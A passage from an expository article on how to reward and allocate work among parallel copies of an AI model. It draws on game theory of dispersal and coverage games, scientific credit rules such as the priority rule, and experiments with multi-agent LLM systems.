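and the whole budget should go to it. For example, a $1 attempt that works half the time scores 0.69, while a 10-cent attempt that works one time in ten scores 1.05. Ten of the cheap attempts also cost $1, and at least one of them succeeds 65% of the time.

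This seems to contradict Kitcher, since it puts all the copies on one method. It does so because Dong and Shigida assume that all attempts fail independently. In Kitcher's problem, every attempt on A fails if A is false, however well each copy works. Spreading copies out helps only when attempts on the same line share some cause of failure. They usually do, even in programming contests, where a model fails some problems on every attempt. Applying the rule to an average success rate therefore overstates the value of the tenth attempt.

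A second attempt can also duplicate less work if it can draw on the first. *ReAPO* (2026) compared independent answers to competition mathematics problems with pairs of attempts in which the model made the second after being told the first was wrong. Independent answers did slightly better when there were very few attempts, but with many attempts, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent answers using about 1.7 times fewer answers. The experiment used one small model and needed a checker that could recognize wrong answers.

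Voting requires several copies to do the same work. If three copies are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one copy, and the vote uses three times as much compute.

Without a vote, someone or something has to pick the best attempt. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), the chance that at least one run was correct kept rising with the number of runs, but all three methods of choosing an answer were correct less often than that. A poor selection method can even make several attempts worse than one. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) had models write database queries and accepted the first of three candidates to return any result. This scored about 11% lower than a single attempt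 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though the three candidates also used a higher temperature, so the selection method may not be the only cause. A designer applying the allocation rule should count how much a copy improves the team's final answer, which can be much less than how much it raises the chance that some copy is right.

Another reason to repeat work is to check whether an existing result is right. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about ten thousand AI agents organized into labs that compete for computing power. One lab reported a small gain from building a language model out of a smaller trained one. Another lab, which had no part in that work, proposed to rebuild the whole training pipeline. It got a noticeably different baseline and a gain more than twice as large. Other labs tested a related claim without exchanging messages and didn't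 all reach the same answer.

The second lab showed that the first lab's number depended on how the experiment was set up, but a designer who counted only coverage would have treated its work as duplication. The second lab's baseline differed because it had assembled its own training data. A copy that reused the first lab's data and code would have been less likely to reveal the problem, so even deliberate repetition works better when the copies don't share everything.

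### Experiments on spreading and repeating

If shared failure is so common, telling copies to take different approaches should help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, using teams of GPT-4o agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of web search, file reading or coding. Three teams worked on each question at the same time. In one version, the model generated their starting plans from the same prompt at a high temperature. In the other, it wrote the plans one after another and was told to make each one different from those before it.

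The deliberately different plans gave no clear advantage. On the 53 easiest questions, the repeated prompt solved more, took less time and cost less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes added unnecessary steps to make a plan different. The allocation rule predicts such a loss when the alternatives are poor. If A had a probability of 0.9 and B had 0.1 in the earlier example, and copies failed independently, the first four copies should all go to A. An instruction to be different would send the second copy to B.

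But the experiment is weak evidence against dividing work in general. The teams treated their plans as suggestions and revised them as they went, so teams with different plans may have done much the same work. The comparison also covered only 53 questions, with three runs of each.

Running several teams did help in itself. When another model call read all three teams' transcripts and chose a final answer, the system solved three more of the 53 easiest questions than a single team did, five more of the 86 medium ones and one more of the 26 hardest. This cost roughly three times as much, so a fairer test of repetition holds the total budget fixed.

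*Failing to Explore* compared one long run of 48 interactions with several shorter runs that split the same budget. The shorter runs usually beat the long one. Across ten model configurations, three tasks and three ways of dividing the budget, splitting it lowered the score in 8 of 90 comparisons. Five of those were on a logic puzzle in which the model had to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

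A single long run could in principle make all the same queries as several shorter ones, so the gain from shorter runs comes from how the models search. In one task, a model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve with several low peaks and one tall, narrow one. In a typical failed run, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and then spent the other 42 near low peaks. The queries in a long run thus tend to fail together, much like copies working on the same hypothesis, and a fresh start gives the model another chance to begin somewhere better.

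*Failing to Explore* also works out when dividing a budget should help. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that one run succeeds with budget $x$. Dividing the budget among $p$ independent runs is better if

$$1-\bigl(1-q(x/p)\bigr)^p > q(x)$$

Suppose a run with a quarter of the budget is half as likely to succeed as a run with the full budget. If one long run succeeds 20% of the time, each short run succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of four short runs succeeds 34% of the time. The long run is the better choice only when its chance of success is above about 91%. This calculation again assumes independent failures, and it doesn't apply if a short run is too short to make useful progress.

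Newer evidence from much longer tasks shows how much this last condition matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the best result of the ten shorter runs. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

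| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.501 | 0.784 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.657 | 0.720 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.625 | 0.653 |

The gains from ten runs over one were large on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question, and small on the three where it works with tools over many steps. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs did better than one once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the total had to reach at least 23 million. All these figures are for the best of the ten results, which is not always possible to identify, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

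McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from the shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. That comparison used only 12 problems, so one or two problems could have decided the result, but Opus 4.6 also did better with one long run on the 86 tasks of TerminalBench.

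## What to pay a copy when others made the same choice

The allocation rule in the previous section requires someone to assign each copy a place. If the copies choose for themselves, the designer can influence them only through the reward for each choice. Collet and Korman studied the version of this problem closest to the case of identical copies. Their dispersal game has $k$ players and a list of sites, each with a value $f(x)$. All players choose a site at the same time, without communicating, and nothing distinguishes one player from another. The team is scored on its coverage.

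A player who shares site $x$ with others, so that $\ell$ players are there in total, receives

$$f(x)\,C(\ell)$$

where $C(1)=1$ and $C$ never rises as $\ell$ grows. Collet and Korman call $C$ a congestion function. To apply it, the designer has to know how many copies chose an item, but not how many are running.

Such a game can have a huge number of equilibria in which the players split up, but players who can't coordinate can't agree on one of them. Collet and Korman therefore consider only symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy. If crowding reduces the payment at all, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. In it, every item that the players ever choose pays the same on average, and no other item pays more.

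### Three payment rules and two hypotheses

In the example with two copies, checking A is worth 1 and checking B is worth 0.5. Let each copy pick A with probability $p$, and let a copy that collides with the other receive a fraction $c$ of the item's value. On average, the two choices then pay

$$\text{A: } (1-p) + c\,p \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.5\,\bigl(p + c\,(1-p)\bigr)$$

With full pay for every copy, $c$ is 1, and both copies choose A, for a coverage of 1.

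With equal shares, $c$ is 1/2. Choosing A earns $1-p/2$ on average, which is never less than 0.5, and choosing B earns $(1+p)/4$, which is never more than 0.5. A is therefore the better choice until $p$ reaches 1, where the two are tied. Both copies choose A, so sharing the reward gains nothing. In this example, B is worth exactly half as much as A. If it were worth slightly more, the copies would sometimes choose it.

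If copies that make the same choice get nothing, $c$ is 0. The expected reward is then $1-p$ for choosing A and $0.5p$ for choosing B, and these are equal when $p$ is 2/3. This is the best shared rule from the first section, with a coverage of 7/6, or about 1.17. Reaching the 1.5 of a clean split requires labels or some other way to tell the copies apart.

For any $c$ up to 1/2, setting the two payments equal gives $p = (2-c)/(3(1-c))$.

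| What each copy gets on a collision | Probability of choosing A | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | 1 | 1 |
| Half the value | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the value | 0.78 | 1.148 |
| Nothing | 0.67 | 1.167 |
| A fine of half the value | 0.56 | 1.148 |
| A fine equal to the value | 0.50 | 1.125 |
| A fine of four times the value | 0.40 | 1.06 |

Fines reduce coverage because they are proportional to value. The fine for colliding on A is twice the fine for colliding on B, so as fines grow, the copies choose A, the better hypothesis, less often. With a very large fine, they would choose A only about a third of the time, and coverage would fall to 1, the same as when both copies choose A.

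### Why zero is the right payment

Paying nothing on a collision gives the best coverage for any number of copies and any list of values. The reason is that the rule pays a copy exactly what its choice is worth to the team. If every copy chooses $x$ slightly more often, coverage from $x$ rises at the rate

$$k\,f(x)\,(1-p(x))^{k-1}$$

A copy that chooses $x$ is paid only if none of the other $k-1$ copies chooses it, so its expected payment is $f(x)(1-p(x))^{k-1}$. Coverage rises with $p(x)$ at $k$ times this amount. When all the chosen items have the same expected payment and no other item has a higher one, shifting a little probability from one item to another can't raise coverage. Larger shifts can't raise it either, because each further bit of probability on an item adds less than the one before.

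Collet and Korman prove this and give the probabilities explicitly:

$$p(x) = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{f(x)^{1/(k-1)}}$$

for the most valuable items, and zero for the rest. The constant $\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example it is 1/3, which gives 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. A new item enters the mixture only if it is worth more than $\alpha^{k-1}$, the amount each copy already expects to earn. Two copies would therefore ignore a third hypothesis worth 0.3 but sometimes check one worth 0.4.

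The equilibrium is also provably stable against small groups of deviators. If a few copies start choosing A more often, A becomes more crowded, and those copies earn less than the ones that kept to the original probabilities.

No other congestion function gives the best coverage for every list of values. Any other function pays or charges something when copies collide, so equal payments no longer imply equal gains in coverage. Collet and Korman's proof uses a long list of items whose values decline very slowly. Under any other function, at most $k-1$ different values could give both equal payments and equal gains in coverage, and the list contains more. Another function may do just as well on a particular list. For example, if all items are worth the same, every function that pays less when more copies choose the same item leads the copies to spread their choices evenly.

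Collet and Korman found it surprising that the best rule is not the most competitive one. They also suggest that aggression between animals of the same species, which seems wasteful, could help the group cover more patches of food.

Even the best symmetric strategy falls short of a perfect assignment, but the gap is limited. Suppose that every copy chooses at random among the $k$ most valuable items, with equal probability. Each of those items then has at least one visitor with probability

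$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k > 1-\frac1e \approx 0.632$$

The copies therefore collect more than 63% of what full coordination would, which is the total value of those $k$ items. The best symmetric strategy does at least as well as this simple one. The guarantee is 75% for two copies and about 65% for ten. The worst case occurs when the $k$ best items are equally valuable and nothing else is worth checking. No payment rule can close the gap with full coordination while all copies follow the same strategy.

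### Payments as measures of contribution

Two of the three payment rules match the measures of credit from the first section. If $\ell$ copies choose the same item $x$, each comes first in $1/\ell$ of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is $f(x)/\ell$, which is what equal sharing pays. A copy's marginal contribution is $f(x)$ if no other copy chose $x$ and zero otherwise, which is what it receives when collisions pay nothing.

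Shapley values always add up to the team's result, which suits a funder with a fixed budget. Paying marginal contributions usually gives a different total. For example, two copies that each choose A with probability 2/3 would receive 2/3 in total on average, although their average coverage is 7/6. With full pay, two copies on A would receive 2 in total for a result of 1. In training, a payment is only a score, so the developer has no budget to balance and can use whichever rule produces better choices.

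*The Function of Prizes*, a blog post, defends the zero payment even for people, where it can seem harsh. It argues that a prize meant to encourage discovery should go to neither of two simultaneous discoverers, because progress would have been almost the same if either one had been absent. Its example is the mathematicians Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős, who in 1949 found a surprisingly simple proof of a result about prime numbers. The post accepts that repeating an experiment can be useful, but argues that repeating a proof is much less so. One reader objected that the number of people who solve a problem depends partly on luck, so a prize small enough to rule out two solutions would also make it more likely that nobody finds one.

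When copies can fail, the designer should withhold payment if two copies *succeed* on the same hypothesis, not if they merely *choose* the same one. In the previous section's example, A was the cause of the fault with probability 0.7, a copy on the true hypothesis found the proof half the time, and the best division of two copies put both on A. Withholding payment when both choose A would wrongly drive one of them to B. Withholding it when both succeed gives a second copy on A an expected payment of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, compared with 0.15 on B, so it stays on A. These figures match the gains in the previous section's table because each copy is again paid its marginal contribution.

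### How science pays for discoveries

Science has a rule that looks similar, the priority rule, which gives credit to the first scientist to make a discovery and little or none to later ones. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends it as a way of distributing researchers among research programs. He argues that it works especially well where successes after the first bring society little extra benefit, which is also the assumption behind coverage. Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that scientists weigh a program's chance of success against their own chance of getting there first, so more of them join the promising programs, but not all of them do.

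The priority rule is nevertheless closer to equal shares than to paying nothing on a collision. In the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, a scientist's chance of winning a race is proportional to their ability and resources. If $n$ equally able scientists enter, each expects $1/n$ of the prize. Two equally fast copies racing to check A would each win half the time and expect 0.5, the same as under equal shares, so both would still choose A. Unlike equal shares, the priority rule pays the winner in full, even if another copy would have finished a minute later.

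In the example with failures, assume that copies can settle into different choices, as scientists can, and that the first to find the proof gets everything. With three copies, each copy on A earns about 0.20 on average, which is more than the 0.15 it could earn alone on B. All three therefore stay on A, and the team succeeds 61% of the time. Moving one to B would raise this to 67.5%. With ten copies, seven work on A and three on B, and the team succeeds 95.7% of the time instead of the best possible 97%. The loss is large for the small team and slight for the large one, which fits Strevens's view that the rule comes close to the best distribution without quite reaching it. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) later examined how the rule can fall short.

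*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the defense of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule discourages scientists from checking them. Giving copies no reward when they make the same choice would likewise discourage them from checking each other's results. A designer who wants a result checked can list the check as a separate item with its own value, so that the copy doing it doesn't count as a duplicate.

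Rubin and Schneider argue that prestige goes to whoever most members of a community come to associate with a discovery, who may not be the first discoverer. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a well-known proof by John von Neumann about quantum mechanics. Few people noticed, and the credit went to John Bell, who found the same flaw in 1964. Paying nothing on a collision avoids the question of who was first, but the designer still has to decide when two pieces of work are the same. This can be difficult with language models, because two copies may describe the same idea in very different words.

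#### Paying the wrong amount on purpose

Another approach is to keep equal shares and change what is shared. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2022) models researchers who choose among projects of different importance and difficulty. Those who succeed at a project divide its credit equally. In general, this doesn't distribute researchers among projects in the best way. Kleinberg and Oren prove that giving some projects more credit than their importance deserves can correct this, as can giving some researchers more than their share, though both seem unfair.

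The first correction also works for two identical copies. Suppose the designer pays equal shares but treats B as if it were worth 0.8 instead of 0.5. A still pays $1-p/2$ on average, while B now pays $0.4(1+p)$. The payments are equal at $p$ = 2/3, which gives the best coverage, 7/6. The right inflated value for B depends on the number of copies, and for ten it is about 0.93. Collet and Korman point out that this method requires knowing how many players there are, whereas paying nothing on a collision doesn't.

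For the second correction, Kleinberg and Oren give each researcher a weight and divide credit in proportion to the weights of those who succeed. The weights fall so steeply that the top researcher takes nearly all the credit for any shared success, and each lower researcher can expect almost nothing from a project unless everyone above them who tries it fails. Each researcher's credit is then roughly what they add to the work of those above them, and every equilibrium in which each researcher chooses one project with certainty divides the work as well as possible. In the two-hypothesis example, the copy with the higher weight would take A and the other would take B, for a coverage of 1.5. But the copies must know which of them has the higher weight, so this method works by giving them labels.

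Bergstrom and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which no change to the credit produces the best division of work, because the credit system has too few adjustable parts.

#### The scoop penalty

*Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a university course project, adds a penalty for being scooped to Kleinberg and Oren's model. Researchers still share the credit for a success, but each also loses a fraction $\rho$ of the project's importance if someone else succeeds at it. In the example with two copies that never fail, each would get $0.5-\rho$ if both chose A. A penalty of $\rho = 0.5$ therefore turns equal shares into the rule that gives copies nothing when they collide, and a larger penalty makes their reward negative.

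When researchers have equal ability and settle on definite projects, equal shares guarantee only about half of the best attainable value. Carmon and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty raises this guarantee to more than two thirds. They suggest setting $\rho$ according to a researcher's own chance of success at the project, so nobody has to calculate the best division centrally. They mention robotic researchers as a possible use. For the two copies, one of their suggested settings gives $\rho$ of about 0.23 and a coverage of 1.14, most of the way from 1 to 7/6. When researchers differ in ability, their proof guarantees only 40% of the best value, which is lower than the guarantee without the penalty, but they consider this bound quite loose.

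Their simulations support that view. They generated 250 random sets of 100 projects and had 50 simulated researchers learn which projects to choose through repeated play. The penalty improved the results of equal shares by roughly 10%, and researchers of equal ability came close to the best division. Results were similar for three learning methods, including one in which a researcher saw only the credit from its own choice. The simulated researchers were simple learning programs, each with its own strategy, so the experiment doesn't establish that copies with shared weights would learn as well.

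Carmon and colleagues also tested rules that reward duplicated work too generously. A small discount for duplicated work can fail to prevent any duplication. Suppose ten copies can each finish any of ten projects, and a copy gets 90% of a project's value if anyone else finishes it too. If one project is slightly more than 1/0.9 times as valuable as each of the others, all ten copies choose it, and the team collects about 11% of the value it could have.

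### How the rule depends on its assumptions

The results for the dispersal game assume that each copy pursues its own payment and treats the others' behavior as fixed. Copies of one model might reason differently, because whatever rule one adopts, the others will probably adopt too. If colliding copies get nothing and both use the same $p$, each expects a payment of $1.5\,p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 1/2, so two copies that reasoned this way would toss a fair coin. Each would expect 0.375 instead of 0.333, but coverage would drop from 1.167 to 1.125.

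Equal shares would have the opposite effect on such copies. The two payments always add up to the coverage, so the common rule that pays the copies most also covers most, with $p$ = 2/3. Which payment works better therefore depends on whether a copy takes the other's choice as given or chooses one rule for both.

Training can avoid this question if each copy's reward adjusts only the probability of the choice that copy made. Training then raises $p$, the probability of choosing A, when A earns a higher average reward than B, and lowers it when B earns more. $p$ settles where the average rewards are equal, which is the equilibrium. Sharing weights causes no problem here, since the copies have only one $p$ to learn. But if the model begins by choosing A 99.9% of the time, it almost never tries B, so it may take a long time to learn that B earns a higher reward.

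A designer who states the rule in a prompt has to rely on the model's reasoning, and Sinishaw and colleagues found that models struggled most with games that reward different choices. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) assumes that players who share a model can use prompts and settings such as temperature to make its probabilities more or less even, but can't change the order in which it ranks the options. In Raghavan's tests, the ranking changed little between prompts, though it could change dramatically between models. For the two copies, this limit does no harm if the model ranks A first, because the best $p$ is above one half. If the model wrongly ranks B first, each copy can choose A at most half the time, and coverage can't exceed 1.125.

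Raghavan tested his theory with Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is valid and nobody else gives it. As predicted, stronger competition favored more varied answers. The best-performing language model also changed with the strength of the competition, so a developer who picks a model by its score on single attempts may not get the best one for a team.

Copies also have to know the values, and they may share a wrong estimate. If B is really worth 1 and A only 0.5, two copies that each choose A with probability 2/3 would achieve a coverage of 1, compared with 0.5 if both had gone to A. Paying nothing on a collision therefore gives some protection against a shared mistake.

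The assumed number of copies can also be wrong. If three copies each use the rule for two, coverage is 1.315, slightly below the best symmetric result of 1.328. But B is much less crowded than it should be, and a copy could raise its expected payment by 50% if it always chose B. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*, prove that one extra player can create a large incentive to deviate, although the incentive stays small if the items are similar in value. Equal shares are less sensitive to this error. If copies are in equilibrium and the team grows by 10%, no copy can gain more than 10% by changing its choice.

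Random choice also has an advantage over a fixed assignment when copies crash. If one copy is assigned to A and the other to B, and the one on A fails to start, the team gets 0.5. If both were choosing A with probability 2/3, the team would still get 0.83 on average from the remaining copy.

The assumption that copies choose only once matters most for long tasks. Korman and Rodeh study a game in which a treasure is hidden in one of several boxes, and each player opens one box per round without learning what the others have opened. The first player to find the treasure gets the reward, but if several players find it first in the same round, they get nothing. The best symmetric strategy is still an equilibrium under this rule. No other rule that treats the players alike can guarantee a better result, even if it includes fines or bonuses for early finds.

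However, the payment no longer equals the marginal contribution, and a copy can gain by abandoning a clean division of the work. Suppose that the treasure is in box 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probability 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Copy 1 plans to open box 1 and then box 3, and copy 2 plans to open box 2 and then box 4, so together they are certain to find it. Copy 2 then has a 40% chance of the reward. If it instead opens box 3 and then box 2, it reaches box 3 before copy 1 and raises its chance to 50%. But nobody opens box 4, so the team's chance of success falls to 90%. If the designer paid copy 2 only for what it added to the final result, it would earn nothing for opening box 3, because copy 1 would have opened that box a round later.

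## How far copies that pursue their own reward fall short of the best division

In the dispersal game, identical players choose once without seeing one another. Copies in a long-running team can often see what the others are working on and switch tasks, so they can settle on different ones. They may also have different options, for example if one copy has a tool that another lacks or has already read the relevant files.

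Game theorists call this a coverage game. Each copy has its own list of options, and the team's total, $W$, is its coverage. Coverage has diminishing returns, also called submodularity: a copy adds no more to a large team than it would add to a smaller part of that team. In symbols,

$$W(S+i)-W(S)\ \ge\ W(T+i)-W(T)\quad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T$$

where $S$ and $T$ are groups of copies with their choices, and $S+i$ is the group after copy $i$ joins. Coverage has this property because an item that is new to the large group is also new to the smaller one. The property also holds when copies can fail, provided they fail independently.

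Returns may not diminish when a work item needs several copies to make much progress, and the guarantees can then be very weak. For example, suppose $j$ copies on one item produce $j^2$ times as much as a single copy. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove a limit which implies that no reward based on the number of copies at each item can guarantee a team of ten more than a tenth of the best value. The rest of this section assumes diminishing returns.

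### Paying each copy what it adds

Suppose the designer rewards each copy by its marginal contribution, which is the team's total minus what the total would be without that copy. The subtracted total depends only on what the other copies do, so if a copy raises its own reward by 0.2 by changing what it does, the team's total also rises by 0.2.

Suppose the copies take turns, and each switches whenever that would raise its reward. Every switch raises the total, so the team never returns to an earlier arrangement. The number of arrangements is finite, so the switching must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. The best division is also an equilibrium, since no switch can raise the total any further.

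When copies split a hypothesis's value equally, a copy can gain by switching even though the team's total falls. Suppose copy 1 can only check hypothesis A, worth 1, while copy 2 can check A or hypothesis B, worth 0.4. If copy 2 starts on B, it gains by joining copy 1 on A, where its share is 0.5, but the team's total drops from 1.4 to 1. The switching still stops eventually because each switch raises a different quantity, as Gairing explains in *Covering Games* (2010). For each hypothesis, this quantity adds what a copy would get there alone, what each would get if there were two, and so on up to the number actually there. In the example, it rises from 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

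Copies of one model can keep duplicating work if they don't take turns switching tasks. If two copies are both on A and both can check B, which is free, each adds nothing by staying on A. If they respond at the same moment, both move to B, and then both move back. Copies that have read the same text are especially likely to do this.

Reaching an equilibrium can also take a long time when each option is a bundle of several items. Gairing proves that finding one is then as hard as any problem in a large class with no known fast general method. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, however, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) simulated 100 storage stations that each chose five files to keep, using equal shares and a rule described below. In the setting for which they report speed, the stations settled after five or six rounds on average and never more than 11.

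### Why an equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum

*Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) proved that an equilibrium in games of this kind is worth at least half of the best attainable value. The proof is short when each copy takes one item. An item is "missed" if the best division covers it but the equilibrium doesn't.

1. The best division assigns each missed item to some copy. That copy could switch to the item now and get its full value, since nobody else is there.
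2. The copy stays where it is, so it must already be earning at least that much. The missed items together are therefore worth no more than all the copies' current rewards.
3. The designer pays for each covered item at most once, so those rewards add up to no more than the team's total.
4. The best value is at most the covered value plus the missed value, and therefore at most twice the team's total.

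The proof assumes only that a copy alone on an item receives the item's full value as its reward, and that the total reward for an item never exceeds its value. Splitting an item's value equally among the copies on it meets both conditions, so it has the same guarantee.

Vetta's theorem covers other totals with diminishing returns, but the bound of one half also requires that an extra copy never lowers the total. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016) note in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* that without this condition, the bound includes a correction that depends on the problem. Carlini's copies may well have broken this condition, since they overwrote one another's fixes.

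Even two copies can end up with little more than half the best possible total. Suppose task A is worth 1, task B is worth 0.99 and a minor check C is worth 0.01. Copy 1 can do A or B, and copy 2 can do A or C. If copy 1 takes A first, copy 2 would add nothing by also doing A, so it takes C. Copy 1 then has no reason to leave A for B, and the total is 1.01. The total would be 1.99 with copy 1 on B and copy 2 on A, but both copies would have to switch to get there.

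The guaranteed share of the best value is higher when copies sometimes fail, because a second copy on the same item then adds value. If each copy succeeds independently with probability $p$, Paccagnan and Marden's formula for marginal-contribution rewards reduces to $1/(1+p)$. Copies that each find the proof half the time are guaranteed at least two thirds of the best value. If the copies tend to fail together, a second copy adds less and this figure is too high.

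#### Why different options cause the loss

In the two-copy case, the team loses value because copy 2 can't do B. If every copy can choose any single item, an equilibrium in which no copy chooses at random is always optimal. Suppose ten copies leave one of the ten most valuable items uncovered. Then at least one copy is working on a less valuable item or sharing an item with another copy. That copy would earn more by switching to the uncovered item, so this isn't an equilibrium.

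This argument doesn't work when copies choose bundles of files. Suppose six files are equally important and every copy can choose any of four bundles: files 1 and 2; files 3 and 4; files 1, 3 and 5; or files 2, 4 and 6. Two copies that have taken the two small bundles cover four files. If only one of them switches to a large bundle, the team still covers four, so neither has a reason to switch, even though the two large bundles together would cover all six.

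A designer can therefore avoid this loss by keeping tasks small and giving every copy the same tools. But copies that start out interchangeable may not stay that way. After a few hours, a copy that has read half of a codebase can do some tasks with much less work than its teammates.

### Paying something on a collision

Gairing designed a payment rule that raises the guarantee from one half to $1-1/e$, or about 63%. When $j$ copies cover the same item, each gets this fraction of its value:

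$$f(j) = (j-1)!\;\frac{e-\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\frac{1}{i!}}{e-1}$$

The formula doesn't require the designer to know the size of the team. The table compares it with the two simpler rules.

| Copies on the item | Marginal contribution | Equal shares | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 0 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 18% |

If copies still get some reward when they collide, one copy can displace another. In the case with A, B and C, copy 2 now gets 0.42 by joining copy 1 on A, compared with 0.01 for C. Copy 1's reward drops to 0.42, so copy 1 moves to B for 0.99. The team then reaches the best total, 1.99.

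Rewarding copies too much for choosing the same item draws too many of them to it. Suppose all $n$ copies can choose A, worth 1, and each also has an item of its own worth slightly less than $1/n$. Under equal shares, all of them can stay on A for a total of 1, although a large team could collect almost 2 by leaving one copy on A and sending the rest to their own items. Under Gairing's rule, a large group on A receives only about 58% of A's value in total, so the copies all stay only if their own items are together worth less than that. The best division is then worth at most about 1.58, so the total of 1 they collect on A is at least about 63% of the best.

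Gairing chose the fractions to balance these two kinds of loss. He also proved that no payment rule based only on the number of copies at an item can guarantee more than $1-1/e$ for teams of every size. This limit doesn't apply when a central program assigns the items. If each copy takes one item and the program knows every copy's options, it can find the best assignment quickly with standard methods.

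Rewards that improve the guarantee for the worst equilibrium can make the best equilibrium worse. Suppose copy 1 can only do A, and copy 2 can do either A or an item worth 0.4. Under Gairing's rule, copy 2 chooses A because it gets 0.42 there, whereas marginal-contribution rewards would keep it on the other item. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (Wesley and Brown, 2026) reports that *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* and later studies examine this trade-off.

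In the dispersal game, giving colliding players no reward produced the best coverage. All its players have the same options and follow the same random rule, so none has a better reason than another to give way. Gairing's rewards help in a different case, when one copy has a good alternative and the other doesn't.

### Paying out of a fixed budget

These rules assume that the designer can pay whatever the formula requires. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a designer with a fixed budget $B$. Each agent decides only whether to take part, and taking part has a cost that the designer doesn't know. They have in mind platforms such as YouTube and their creators. For copies of a model, the budget could be computing time, and the cost could be how much of it a copy needs to finish its task.

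Their rule divides the budget according to marginal contributions. If $v(S)$ is the value that a group $S$ produces, member $i$ gets

$$B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S-i)}{v(S)}$$

where $S-i$ is the group without $i$. An agent outside the group gains by joining if this payment would exceed its cost $c_i$, which is the same as

$$v(S+i)\,\bigl(1-c_i/B\bigr) > v(S)$$

Every profitable decision to join or leave therefore raises the product of the group's value and one factor of $(1-c_i/B)$ for each member. As before, these changes must end in an equilibrium.

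Let $\lambda$ be the highest cost of any one copy, as a fraction of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the best group the budget could pay for if the designer knew all the costs is worth at most $(2-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ times the equilibrium. If no copy's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the equilibrium is worth at least 47% of the optimum, and this guarantee approaches half as individual costs shrink. No rule that ignores costs and makes no random choices can guarantee more than half.

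Dividing the budget by Shapley values instead can leave the agents with no equilibrium in definite choices, so they may keep joining and leaving. This surprised Anagnostides and colleagues, because Shapley values guarantee such an equilibrium in many related games. Even so, if agents learn from experience until no fixed choice would have done much better, their average result has nearly the same guarantee of one half under either rule.

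### Copies that act as if they were alone

All the guarantees for coverage games so far assume that every copy can see what the others have chosen. A "blind" copy can't, so it acts as if it were alone and takes the most valuable item it can. The other copies may still see its choice and adjust their own choices to it.

With at least one blind copy among $n$, the guarantee under marginal-contribution pay is

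$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{1+\text{number blind}},\ \frac1n\right\}$$

For ten copies, this gives the following guarantees.

| Blind copies out of ten | Marginal-contribution pay | Best rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 or 10 | 10% | 10% |

In the worst case with nine blind copies, each can choose item A, worth 1, or an item of its own worth 0.99, and a tenth copy can choose only A. All nine blind copies choose A, so the team gets 1 instead of the 9.91 it would get if each of them chose its own item.

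In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) computed the best possible reward rule for 15 agents. When one or more agents were blind, it guaranteed no more than rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution. Singh and Brown then proved this for any number of agents. They also proved that no rule can guarantee more than half the value of the best division if even one agent can't see one other agent.

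The case with A, B and C shows why Gairing's rule loses its advantage when copies are blind. If copy 1 is blind, it doesn't notice copy 2 joining it on A, so it never moves to B. Changing the payment for sharing an item doesn't make copy 1 move, because it doesn't know it is sharing.

The guarantee also depends on whether the others can see the blind copy. If one copy in ten neither sees the others nor is visible to them, the guarantee under marginal-contribution rewards drops from one half to one third of the best division's value. A copy that is too busy to read about its teammates' work should therefore still announce its own. Singh and Brown find that the guarantee remains one half as long as at least one copy in every pair can see the other, as happens when copies choose in sequence and each sees only the earlier choices.

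#### Which copies need to see which

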